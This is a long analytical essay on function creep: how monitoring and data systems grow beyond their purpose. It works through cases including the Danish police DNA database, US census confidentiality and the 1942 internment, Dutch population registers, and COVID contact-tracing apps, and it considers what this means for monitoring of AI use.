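# How monitoring built for AI safety or AI welfare could expand into general surveillance

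## What function creep is and the stages at which it happens

Function creep is the expansion of a data system beyond its original purpose, through steps that each look small but change what the system is. Researchers have described it in police databases, communications records and face recognition. Companies and governments are now building ways to monitor how people use AI systems, usually to prevent serious harm, and the resulting records could also be used for other purposes. The history of older systems makes it easier to judge how likely that is and what might stop it.

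Denmark's police DNA database is an example of function creep. It opened in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and the police could register only people charged with those crimes. Nobody had mentioned burglary in the six years of political debate beforehand. In autumn 2000 the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, found that the rules barred them from registering burglars but let them store unidentified DNA profiles from any crime scene. A newer laboratory technique could read DNA from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars tended to leave behind. As Bøge and Lauritsen recount in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, one early match ended in 44 counts of burglary and theft, and other districts took up the method. By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than profiles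 of all other kinds together. In 2005 parliament changed the law so that the police could register burglars as well.

### Hard to see, transformative, open to dispute

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", usually as a criticism, but *The concept of function creep*, by the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), was the first to analyse the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" is the job people set the system up to do, which is narrower than everything it can do. For example, the Danish DNA database could compare any two profiles, but its job was to compare them in a few kinds of case.

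Function creep can happen "imperceptibly" without being secret. The Bornholm success, for example, became public within months. People tend to miss how the steps add up, partly because there may be no single moment of choice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision". Habit also contributes. According to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article on how the law makes surveillance normal, people get used to small intrusions and resign themselves to them. Courts and lawmakers then look to what people expect when they decide what counts as a privacy violation, so the next intrusion is less likely to count as one.

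The change also has to be transformative, which is how Koops distinguishes creep from ordinary innovation. Every useful system acquires new uses, but creep is a change in kind that people treat as a change in amount. The Danish database grew from about 400 people in January 2001 to more than 110,000 profiles, and as it grew, a tool for murder and rape cases became a routine part of all police investigation.

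The change is contestable because nobody has properly acknowledged it, and the discussion that should have come before it still needs to happen. The word "creep" is pejorative, but on Koops's account using it demands a debate and does not settle that the new use is wrong. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of forensic DNA databases, gives an older and looser definition that covers changes in the use of a technology, especially added uses. That definition is easier to apply, but it includes additions that everyone noticed and agreed to.

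Koops's definition distinguishes function creep from some related problems. In a data breach, an outsider obtains data that the operator meant to keep private. The operator's purpose has not changed, and the remedy is better security. A police officer who looks up a former partner in a register is breaking the operator's own rules, and the operator can punish that. Function creep often breaks no rules, and security measures and disciplinary codes do little to prevent it when the operator can lawfully change the system's purpose. The Bornholm police, for example, took blood samples from people facing burglary charges and compared them with the database, but did not register the samples because that would have been illegal.

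Function creep is harder to distinguish from an openly debated new law. If legislators acknowledge that a bill will turn a system into something else, argue about it and pass it anyway, that is not function creep in Koops's sense, even if the result is unwelcome. But a public vote does not rule out function creep. The Danish vote of 2005 ratified a practice that had already become the database's main use. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a more awkward case from Sweden. In the early 1970s Swedish law allowed preventive surveillance, including phone tapping, of foreigners whom the state believed to be members of terrorist organisations but could not deport. There were usually between zero and three such people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the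 measure to citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007 a new law gave the Security Service a much wider mandate for preventive surveillance, and the government cited the 1970s act to argue that this was not unprecedented. All of this happened in public documents, but the government did not admit how large the change was, and Koops's definition depends on whether such a change is acknowledged.

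### Three ways for surveillance to grow

Naarttijärvi reserves "function creep" mainly for growth in scope, when surveillance extends to more people, groups or subjects. Surveillance can also grow while its scope stays the same.

Function creep can happen when a technology's affordances, the things it lets its user do, change. Communications metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. In the 1960s it meant the numbers that someone dialled from a landline. It now includes a phone's location minute by minute, and computers can analyse it in bulk. Data collected under the same mandate therefore gave a far more detailed picture of a person. Swedish legislators still repeated, almost word for word, the old finding that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls, and changed course only after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

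The other way is the safeguard rollback, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections weaken, typically because someone argues that they keep the measure from working. The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. A later evaluation found this hard to satisfy because evidence of future crimes is scarce, and where it exists the police would normally open an ordinary investigation. So in 2015 the requirement became a "significant risk", with a lower threshold still for people who belonged to or supported a suspect organisation. A critic who looks only for new purposes would miss this change. Naarttijärvi wants such rollbacks watched separately because they are technical and attract little attention.

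### The six stages of a monitoring system

Knowing where a monitoring system expands is useful because a limit at one point may not prevent expansion at others. Such a system can be split into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What counts as expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The operator records something about a person or event | New kinds of data, new places, new groups of people |
| Retention | The operator keeps the record for a time, the retention window, before deletion | A longer window, or no deletion |
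| Identification | Someone ties the record to a particular person | Names attached to records that had none, or easier rules for attaching them |
| Access | Someone consults the record | New readers, or weaker conditions for the same readers |
| Linkage | Someone joins records about the same person from separate databases | New databases in the join |
| Action | Someone treats a person differently because of the record | New grounds for acting, or heavier consequences |

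The Danish database expanded at nearly every stage. The new laboratory technique widened collection because police could now get data from a bottle left at a crime scene. The gap in the law allowed retention of profiles from unidentified people, whom police later identified from suspects' blood samples. Action spread from murder to burglary and then, in Copenhagen, to drug dealing, where police used cigarette butts to connect sellers with the hash stalls they had abandoned. Access also widened, and by 2004 Danish police routinely exchanged profiles with other European forces. Linkage came last and went badly, as described below.

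AI affects some stages more than others. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) sorts 321 reported incidents using the legal scholar Daniel Solove's classification of privacy harms, and places 150 of them under surveillance. In 102 of these, AI affected the collection stage by making surveillance more pervasive through physical sensors and devices. In 32, it increased the scale of surveillance by linking different sources and gathering more personal data. In the other 16, it made no meaningful difference. The study found no case in which AI had created an entirely new surveillance risk.

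Identification is a separate stage because a system can hold the information needed to identify someone without identifying them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state scheme that ties each AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, to a verified person or organisation. One government agency holds the identity and another holds the link to the agent, so neither can identify the owner alone, but a state that compels both agencies can. Such a scheme could expand without any change to the data if the rules for combining the two records were loosened.

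### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Data protection law has two general rules against function creep. Data minimisation requires an organisation to collect and keep no more data than its stated purpose needs, so it applies at the first two stages. Purpose limitation applies later, once the data exists, and allows an organisation to use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data.

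*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that purpose limitation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has two parts. An organisation must specify an explicit and legitimate purpose at the outset, and it must not process the data further in a way incompatible with that purpose. A new use may still go ahead if it is close enough to the old one, if the person consents, or if it has another legal basis, such as the needs of scientific research. The rule therefore requires an organisation to justify a new purpose, but it does not confine the data to the original one.

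Engineers can build part of the rule into the system. *You Still See Me* (2024), a paper on data protection and AI surveillance, discusses limits on how many times data can be accessed, when it is available and what kinds of computation can be run on it. Such limits are harder to get around than a written policy, at least until someone with authority over the system changes the design. They can also hurt the people they protect. One proposal would have police software pause for a human decision whenever a use looked incompatible. Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that a person may need the processing to go through, for instance to get identity documents.

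### Whether creep is the exception, and whether it is bad

Kornweitz, writing for the AI Now Institute, objects to the term "function creep" itself because it implies that a system has a settled function from which it occasionally departs. On this view, algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, and they normally change function. A face recognition model, for example, can serve a shop, an employer or a police force. Calling such changes exceptions gives undue credit to the people who claim to have them under control. Kornweitz adds that a new use can do damage even if it never occurs. When the UN's World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying intelligence to the United States. The programme said Palantir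 had no access to the personal data.

The Syrian case is a good reason to count fear of a future use among the harms of monitoring, but it is a poor example of function creep because no function had changed. If the term also covers what someone might one day do with a system, it becomes less useful for identifying which systems have changed. Kornweitz's point about capacity is stronger. The capacity for new uses exists from the start, so a promise about purpose is not enough on its own.

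Surveillance expands only when people put the available capacity to use. Gary Marx (2022), in *Complex Problems and Simple Solutions*, a critique of common beliefs about surveillance, calls it a fallacy that technology drives itself and that its adoption is inevitable. The last part of the Danish case supports this. In 2005 seven European countries agreed to connect their police DNA databases, so that one force could query another's and learn within 15 minutes whether there was a match. The network was due in August 2011. Some countries had no database, some governments could not win a majority for the legal changes, the profiles did not fully correspond, and much of the software could not communicate. Five years after the deadline, Bøge and Lauritsen found the network only partly working. Most of these legal and technical obstacles were not intended as protections, but they delayed an expansion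 that governments openly wanted.

Not every new use is bad. The exchange of DNA profiles helped connect a Danish man to a murder in Norway. Kornweitz gives another example, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues repurposed a system that scored patients' health risks to test the system itself. They found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used the cost of care as a measure of need and less money was spent on Black patients. A rule that limited every system to its first use would have blocked this discovery.

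But a benefit alone does not make a new use legitimate. Bornholm's method caught burglars, and Danish legislators might well have approved it in 2000, but nobody asked them until it was normal practice. A new use is better judged by whether someone with the authority to refuse it had a real chance to do so, knowing what it would change.

### Monitoring for AI safety and for AI welfare

AI safety monitoring means watching how AI systems behave and how people use them, in order to prevent serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in this tracking the systems that developers run internally, tracking who uses cloud computing and hardware "for what and where", and monitoring users. User monitoring there already aims to find both malicious people who may misuse a system and vulnerable people whom it may harm psychologically. The same conversation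 could be relevant to both aims, but a would-be attacker and someone in distress call for different responses. AI welfare monitoring means watching AI systems, or how people treat them, to protect any interests the systems may have. Examining how people treat a chatbot also requires records of what they wrote.

### What cases can and cannot establish

Evidence about function creep comes mostly from cases that were written about because something went wrong. Researchers have little reason to write about a database that has been used as intended for thirty years. Sweden's refusal to extend preventive surveillance lasted from the 1970s until 2007, but Naarttijärvi's account presents it as the prelude to its collapse. If creep is hard to notice, some of it has also gone unrecorded, though this opposite bias is probably smaller.

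Known cases of function creep can't show how often it happens, because calculating a rate also requires a count of the systems that stayed within their purpose. A well-documented case can show one way that a system's use expanded, who expanded it and what they needed to do so, which is enough reason to check other systems for the same weakness. Safeguards are similarly hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard would stop powerful people if none have tried to get past it.

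## Census data: when the protecting law is changed

Powerful people have tried several times to get around the confidentiality of the United States census, so outsiders can judge how strong it is. A census is an obvious target because it covers nearly everyone, the law compels people to answer, and each form ties an address to facts such as race or ancestry. A statute has protected individual answers since 1929, and the best-documented release of names to investigators came after Congress had suspended that protection.

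### From a promise to a law

In 1910 President William Howard Taft assured Americans that the census had nothing to do with taxes, military service or law enforcement, and that answering it could not harm them. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) recounts how officials in the First World War used individual answers from that census to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. The officials argued that a presidential proclamation did not have the force of law and that the confidentiality statute of the time covered only businesses. In the early 1920s the Census Bureau also regularly gave the tax authorities the ages of children, to help them tax firms that employed child labour.

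Congress extended the statute to individuals in 1929. The bureau could now use their answers only for statistics, only its sworn employees could read them, and nobody could use them "to the detriment" of the people they concerned. A year later the Attorney General upheld the bureau's refusal to give the Labor Department a list of women living in Rochester, New York, with their occupations. People who answered the 1940 census therefore had a legal guarantee that had already once kept census records from another part of the government.

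In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted an amendment to the law protecting census data that would have opened individual records to the FBI and military intelligence. According to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to give information about people under investigation, including in a case involving a Japanese American. The census director, William Lane Austin, fought the amendment, and the Roosevelt administration dropped it early in 1940. The administration feared that the change would discourage people from answering the census and would be unwise in an election year, according to Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, a 2006 reply to a former deputy director of the Census Bureau.

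Those reasons no longer applied after the census and the election. Early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire and replaced him with J.C. Capt, a political administrator, who began working for repeal within days. His bill passed the Senate that August but stalled in a suspicious House committee. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, he proposed an executive order, but that failed too. The budget director then refused to include the repeal in the administration's draft of a war powers bill, so in February 1942 Capt arranged for it to reach the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment. The committee approved it quickly, and in late March it became Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act.

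Section 1402 allowed the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the bureau, to give any record to any agency whose head asked in writing and needed it for "the conduct of the war". The section covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, so it applied to answers people had given two years earlier under the old guarantee. The *New York Times* reported in February 1942 that officials wanted census data to help find Japanese people who had evaded removal from coastal areas.

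Capt, who was responsible for the confidentiality of the census, pursued the repeal through four different channels, so accounts that treat it as a decision of Congress leave out much of this history. The statute had given Capt's predecessor, Austin, firm grounds for refusing, but those grounds were useful only to a director who wanted to refuse.

### What the bureau released under the exception

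In August 1943, the Treasury Department, which then included the Secret Service, asked the Census Bureau for the names of people of Japanese descent in the Washington area. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt. The bureau handed over the names within seven days, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. The release was legal under Section 1402. The list named 76 people, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*, and a copy survived in Roosevelt's presidential library.

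These documents settle a long argument by showing that the bureau did release Japanese Americans' individual records, which its leaders had generally denied. They don't show whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list, and they don't confirm what many Japanese Americans have long suspected, that the army used census names on the West Coast. Scientific American's *Confirmed* notes that the researchers found five later requests in the same files, none about Japanese Americans.

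The surviving files are too incomplete to show that the Washington list was the only one. The researchers found no record of it in the bureau's own archive. They found the correspondence in the papers of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, which they believe are also incomplete. Presidential rules required agencies to send the Budget Bureau a copy of any request for statistical information, but a request for a list of suspects was not statistical, so the rules did not cover it. Once releases became routine, agencies often bypassed the Commerce Department too by going directly to census officials.

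Business records give a better idea of how widely agencies used the exception. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine releases of business data between August 1942 and November 1945, but a budget official's letters list at least 31 requests in a little over three months of 1942. Some agencies wanted production figures for individual factories, which fits a war measure. Lawmakers had discussed the exception as a way to find enemy aliens, but within a year the Treasury was using it to get mailing lists of department stores, hat shops and shoe shops, so that it could send them war bond posters. The Commerce Department prepared the lists before the Treasury secretary had signed the required letter.

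Congress let Section 1402 lapse in March 1947, and the 1929 rules applied again. Later that year the Federal Munitions Board, a military procurement body, asked for confidential data on manufacturers. After long consultations, the agencies agreed that the bureau would first need a waiver from each firm or person concerned. The expiry therefore restored a limit on new releases, but it didn't affect records that other agencies already held. Officials soon forgot the earlier releases. In 1958 a senior member of the government's statistical office wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which confidential data of this kind had gone to law enforcement.

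### How tables without names locate a group

The bureau could help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast without Section 1402, because it had already tabulated the number of people of "Japanese race" by city block and other small areas. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that these tables "revealed no one's individual identity" but showed which blocks to go to.

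A government that has decided to act against everyone in a group has little need for their names. Suppose a census table shows 60 people of Japanese ancestry on one block and none on the blocks around it. Soldiers with orders to remove all of them can use the table to decide where to go and how much transport to bring, and can learn people's names when they arrive. If only 52 people come forward, the soldiers also know from the table to keep looking for the other eight. Identification, one of the six stages of a monitoring system, can come last in this case, after the harmful action has begun.

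Anderson and Seltzer propose the category "meso data" for totals covering areas small enough that someone can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. It falls between "micro data", which are individual records, and "macro data", which are totals for large areas. Confidentiality laws usually protect micro data but not totals. Meso data has no exact boundary, because the risk depends on how concentrated a group is and on what the authorities intend, but they point out that statisticians also have to decide what counts as "urban" or "employed".

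The documents show that the bureau gave this help willingly. In January 1942, while discussing the release of small-area data to military intelligence, Capt told an advisory committee that the law required him to keep individual information confidential, but that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese people, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". In March, shortly before Section 1402 became law, he told the statistician he had assigned to the army not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits".

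The army then confined more than 120,000 people. The tables made the removal more efficient, but nobody can tell from these records whether it would have failed without them. The federal commission that later investigated the policy blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Even Hoover, who wanted census records on individual suspects, thought the government had not made a security case for mass removal.

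The bureau produced similar tables after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In August 2002 it gave the customs service a list of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. A second set, in December 2003, filled more than a thousand pages and sorted the people in each postal code into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Lebanese. The public found out in July 2004, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained papers and published them as *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*. A customs official said in these papers that the figures would help the service choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency. The group found no indication that the customs service or its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, had asked for similar figures on any other ethnic group.

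El-Badry and Swanson (2007) doubted the explanation in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, because many of the listed cities had no airport and 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently in the 2000 census. The actual use remains unknown. The census director, Louis Kincannon, said that a junior customs employee could not work the bureau's public website and asked a junior census employee for help. Anyone with enough skill could have made the same tables, and making them broke no law.

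Within a few months the bureau announced that it would no longer help law enforcement or intelligence agencies with tables on ethnic groups and other "sensitive" populations. Clemetson's *Coalition Seeks Action on Shared Data on Arab-Americans* reports that the customs service began to require senior approval for such requests. These rules might well have stopped the 2003 release, in which a casual request produced a thousand pages of ancestry data. But they are internal policies that later officials can withdraw, and they do not affect what anyone can extract from published data.

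### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

Some governments keep a permanent register of every resident, which can be more dangerous than a census because officials keep names and current addresses for everyday use. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) examines the role of population data systems in human rights abuses, and the best-known example is the Netherlands under German occupation. Dutch municipal registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative reasons. In 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register as such, and Dutch officials matched the results to the existing records. Nobody had to repeal a confidentiality law to get this information, because the state already used it for administration.

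About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with roughly two fifths in Belgium and a quarter in France. Few of those deported survived, so deportation rates were close to these figures. Historians dispute how much of the difference the registers explain, though it is often cited as proof of how much a good register can help persecutors. The occupiers and their collaborators also made lists of Jews in Belgium and France. The Netherlands had a German civilian administration in which the SS was strong, while Belgium and much of France were under military government. People in the three countries also differed in how early they understood the danger and how easily they could hide or escape.

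Comparisons within the Netherlands help to separate these causes. Survival rates varied widely between municipalities that used the same registration system, so the registers cannot explain the whole outcome. They did make it much harder to avoid notice, and members of the Dutch resistance thought them important enough to attack the Amsterdam registry in 1943 and set fire to its files. The most defensible conclusion is that the registers made deportation easier in a country where several other conditions also favoured it.

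Distrust of official counting outlasted the occupation, though later worries about privacy and computers also contributed to it. The Dutch government held its last conventional census in 1971. The law required another in 1981, but El-Badry and Swanson report that the government postponed it indefinitely because public distrust was so high. For 2001, Statistics Netherlands compiled a substitute from surveys and administrative records. Public resistance to the conventional census thus led the state to rely more on linking records it already held.

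### How the law did against regulators and courts

The American protections, now part of Title 13 of the United States Code, faced a serious peacetime test in the 1950s. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, asked the Census Bureau for companies' returns, and the bureau refused. Ed Goldfield, a census official, suggested that the commission send the companies the same questions under its own name. But the guarantee of confidentiality had made the census returns more valuable as evidence. Goldfield recalled the investigators replying that they preferred the census forms because companies had filled them in honestly, believing that no harm would follow.

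The commission then went to the companies instead of the bureau, demanding the copies of their returns that census officials had encouraged them to keep. The St. Regis Paper Company refused, and in December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The majority held that Title 13 restricted what officials could do with the forms they received but did not cover copies in a company's own files. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government had promised not to use the answers for "taxation, investigation, or regulation" and was now haggling over the scope of its promise.

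Congress reversed the result within a year, making the retained copies immune from legal process in October 1962. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee had wanted instead to let antitrust investigators see the original returns too. But the bureau's director, Richard Scammon, had already warned that some of the largest companies were holding back reports because of the litigation, and trade associations and economists supported him at the hearings.

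A dispute at the Bureau of Mines during the same years shows how much the statute mattered. The bureau collected figures from oil companies on forms that promised confidentiality, but no law as strict as Title 13 backed that promise. In 1957 the Attorney General demanded the records for an antitrust case. The bureau's director objected, but his superiors gave in. The Census Bureau faced similar demands and did not hand over its forms. Anderson and Seltzer found that even the officials responsible for protecting statistics across the government could not block the Mines release and hoped to keep it quiet.

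The successful defence in 1962 is little guide to what would happen to a less powerful group. The companies had lawyers, a friendly hearing in Congress and the ability to damage national statistics by not responding. Japanese Americans in 1942 had no comparable influence, and the war made resistance politically risky. Also, according to Anderson, Congress did not remove most of the language authorising the release of individual records until 1976.

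The Supreme Court read the strengthened law broadly in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Local governments that believed the 1980 census had missed some of their residents wanted the bureau's address lists so they could challenge the count. The Court unanimously refused, holding that confidentiality covered the raw data, including addresses, and that neither freedom of information law nor the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit could override it. This eased the worry St. Regis had raised about access through legal demands, but the decision rested on a statute, which Congress can still rewrite.

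In December 1983, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the law for a census planned that year. The law allowed municipalities to use the returns to correct their population registers. The court accepted the census but struck down this use, along with provisions for passing data to other authorities. It reasoned that people could not tell what would happen to their answers if officials mixed statistics with administration. It also derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. Under this right, people decide in principle how others use their personal data. The government held the census in 1987 under a revised law.

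A German government that wanted to repeat Capt's manoeuvre would therefore need more than an amendment to a larger bill, because the court could strike the amendment down. Parliament may restrict the right by a clear law that serves an important public interest, and a court's ruling protects people only if the government obeys it. Such a right would still have addressed the main weakness in the American case, where the same legislature that made the promise could withdraw it after people had answered.

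### The American census in 2025 and 2026

Title 13 was still in force as of late 2026, but the Trump administration had made or proposed several related changes. In 2025, privacy lawsuits challenged the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, over its access to data at other agencies. The government later moved to share tax and health data with immigration authorities. The lawsuits did not implicate the Census Bureau when OPB (2025) reported on them in June 2025, but one expert feared that the public would not distinguish between agencies.

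In January 2026 the bureau deleted a regulation on requests for personal information from historical census records, which repeated the old rule against using information to anyone's detriment. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the rule in the statute applies without any regulation. That is legally sound, and the deletion did not authorise any new release. A month later House Oversight Democrats (2026), political opponents of the administration, alleged in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Homeland Security clearly intended to obtain agencies' confidential data illegally for its deportation campaign.

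The Commerce Department made a larger change in June, when it banned "noise infusion", the practice of slightly altering published figures at random. If a block has only a few residents, someone can combine its exact tables for age, sex and race, treat them as a set of equations, and work out who lives there. Noise makes the solution unreliable. The practice already had opponents. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Alabama brought against the bureau's privacy methods in 2021.

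The bureau must now rely mainly on withholding figures or making them coarser, for example by rounding them or combining areas. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the bureau's acting director, George Cook, said its reading of Title 13 had not changed and still forbade tables from which someone could reconstruct individual answers. Officials presented the ban as a way to make the figures more accurate and easier to trust. If they apply Title 13 strictly, they will probably publish less information about small places, and the bureau has already indefinitely delayed releasing 2025 data from the American Community Survey, its main annual survey. If they accept more risk to keep the tables detailed, the ban rolls back a safeguard, as Naarttijärvi described happening in Sweden. Cook's colleagues said the acceptable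 level of risk was a policy decision, which leaves the choice to officials.

In September the bureau published a proposed rule for the 2030 count, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). It would remove questions about race and ethnicity from the census form. It would also exclude unauthorised immigrants and others without a green card from the totals used to distribute seats in Congress, and might add a question about legal status, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objected to the bureau's proposal to check or fill in answers using tax and other administrative records.

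Removing race from the form would take away the category the army used in 1942, but it would also make discrimination and undercounting harder to measure. A question about legal status would add a category that immigration authorities have an immediate reason to want. Title 13 would forbid the bureau from handing over individual answers. But a table of legal status by small area could still show agents where to look, as the Japanese American tables did, unless the bureau withheld it or made it too coarse to use. The 2004 policy on sensitive populations would be relevant, but officials could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

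It is unclear how much data the bureau and Homeland Security already exchange. The government watchdog group CREW (2026) requested their data-sharing agreements, and Homeland Security replied that it could not identify any. There may be none, or its search may have missed them. Title 13 was written mainly to control what leaves the bureau, but the proposal would bring in records from other agencies to establish who people are and whether to count them.

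## Contact tracing apps: when police powers reach stored data

American investigators could not lawfully read individual census answers until Congress suspended the statute that kept those answers confidential. Many of the contact tracing systems that governments launched in 2020 had no such statute. Officials promised that the data would be used only for public health, but their promises could not override the general powers police already had to demand records.

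Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected, so that they can take a test or isolate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments built phone apps for this at about the same time but chose different designs and passed different laws. That makes the apps easier to compare than most cases of function creep, although police and courts also behave differently from country to country. Some of the most useful comparisons are between two apps in the same country.

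### Who can read the list of contacts

Singapore's TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, was a centralised app. Phones collected the records, but only a government server could link them to people. Users registered a phone number and, from June 2020, a national identity number. The server stored these details and sent each phone a supply of temporary codes, made by encrypting the user's identity with a key that only the server held. The phone broadcast one code at a time over Bluetooth and changed it every few minutes. Nearby phones running the app stored the code, the time and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.

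Vivian Balakrishnan (2020), the minister in charge, told parliament in *TraceTogether Programme* that phones deleted these records after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the log went to the health ministry. The server then decrypted the codes, giving contact tracers a list of people to call.

A thief who stole the phone would have found only unreadable codes. The police could order the owner to hand over the phone, and the government could decrypt its log using the server's records. Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that when a user left the programme and the government deleted the registration, nobody could decrypt the codes that other devices had picked up from that user.

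Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, released a decentralised alternative in May 2020 called exposure notification. Each phone generates a random key every day, without registering with anyone, and uses it to produce the codes it broadcasts. Nearby phones store those codes for 14 days. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, their phone uploads its recent daily keys to a server. Every other phone regularly downloads these keys, works out which codes they would have produced, and checks its own log for them. If it finds a match, it warns its owner without reporting the match to the server.

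Police who served an order on the health authority would therefore get the random keys of people who had tested positive, which the server already distributes to every phone, and perhaps some records of internet connections. They would not get a list of contacts, because the authority has none. Officers who seized a phone could look for the codes it had stored, but they would need the daily keys from a second phone to identify whose they were. With both phones, they could in principle show that the two had been close together. This takes much more work than asking an agency for a list, and it helps only with people the police have already identified.

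Contact tracers don't get a list either, which is a drawback. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore aims to keep coronavirus contact tracing app voluntary, considers other devices* reports that Balakrishnan wanted to avoid both a state that knew everything and an anonymous system in which nobody had an overall view. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020) reports that in June 2020 the government dropped its plan to use the Apple and Google system, saying it did not suit local conditions. But iPhones suspended Bluetooth scanning by centralised apps whenever they were in the background, and repeated talks with Apple did not solve this. Singapore instead began handing out small wearable tokens that did the same job.

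Other systems recorded visits to places instead of encounters between phones. Visitors scanned a QR code at the door of a restaurant or shop, and the operator stored a name, contact details and the time. A detective looking for witnesses can use these records immediately because they list the people who were there, though they don't show who sat near whom.

### Singapore: a minister forgets the criminal procedure code

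On 5 June 2020 Balakrishnan assured parliament that TraceTogether data was "only used for contact tracing", and in the same speech he announced that the app had begun to register identity numbers. Lim (2021), an opposition member, said in the speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that several ministers gave similar "blanket assurances" over the following months.

On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, Balakrishnan admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance. He added that the police could obtain phone and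 banking records in the same way, even where specific privacy laws protected them.

Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code covered every record in the country unless a law exempted it, so police could obtain TraceTogether data from the first day, although nobody had decided to make the app a police tool. A minister could sincerely mean to limit the data's use and still be wrong about the limit, because he was thinking about the app rather than the Code.

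The government acknowledged its error, and in February parliament passed a law to restrict police use. Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists the seven categories of crime for which the police could still use the data:

- offences with explosives, firearms or other dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- killing, or causing life-threatening injury
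- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

The limits applied regardless of what other laws allowed, and an official who broke them faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, and the criminal investigation department had to approve it.

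The new law was much narrower than the code but wider than the original promise, and it made criminal investigation an official purpose of the app. Some members immediately asked the government to add molestation and offences against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes, but he refused because he considered them less serious than the seven categories. Seriousness is a matter of degree, and a later government could judge it differently.

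By April 2022, the police had requested TraceTogether data only once, according to Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*. They made the request after a murder in May 2020 and obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The disclosure did not visibly reduce participation, which rose from 78% in early January to more than 80% by February. But those figures include everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, even if they then left it at home.

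### Western Australia: seven requests in six months

The SafeWA check-in app went live on 25 November 2020. The state's premier, Mark McGowan, wrote on Facebook that only authorised contact tracers would have access to the data. Ten days later, registration became compulsory for people entering many venues, who could use the app or sign a paper list. Anyone who refused faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to A$50,000. Christopher Dawson, who was both the state's emergency coordinator and its police commissioner, issued the order.

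On 12 December, Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, was shot dead at a Perth racing venue. Two days later the police obtained an order for the check-in data, using a power to demand business records. Morris and Bunn (*When Trust Fails Purpose*, 2023) doubt that a health department's tracing data counts as a business record, but the state's lawyers supported the police. On 23 December the department handed over details of 1,639 check-ins.

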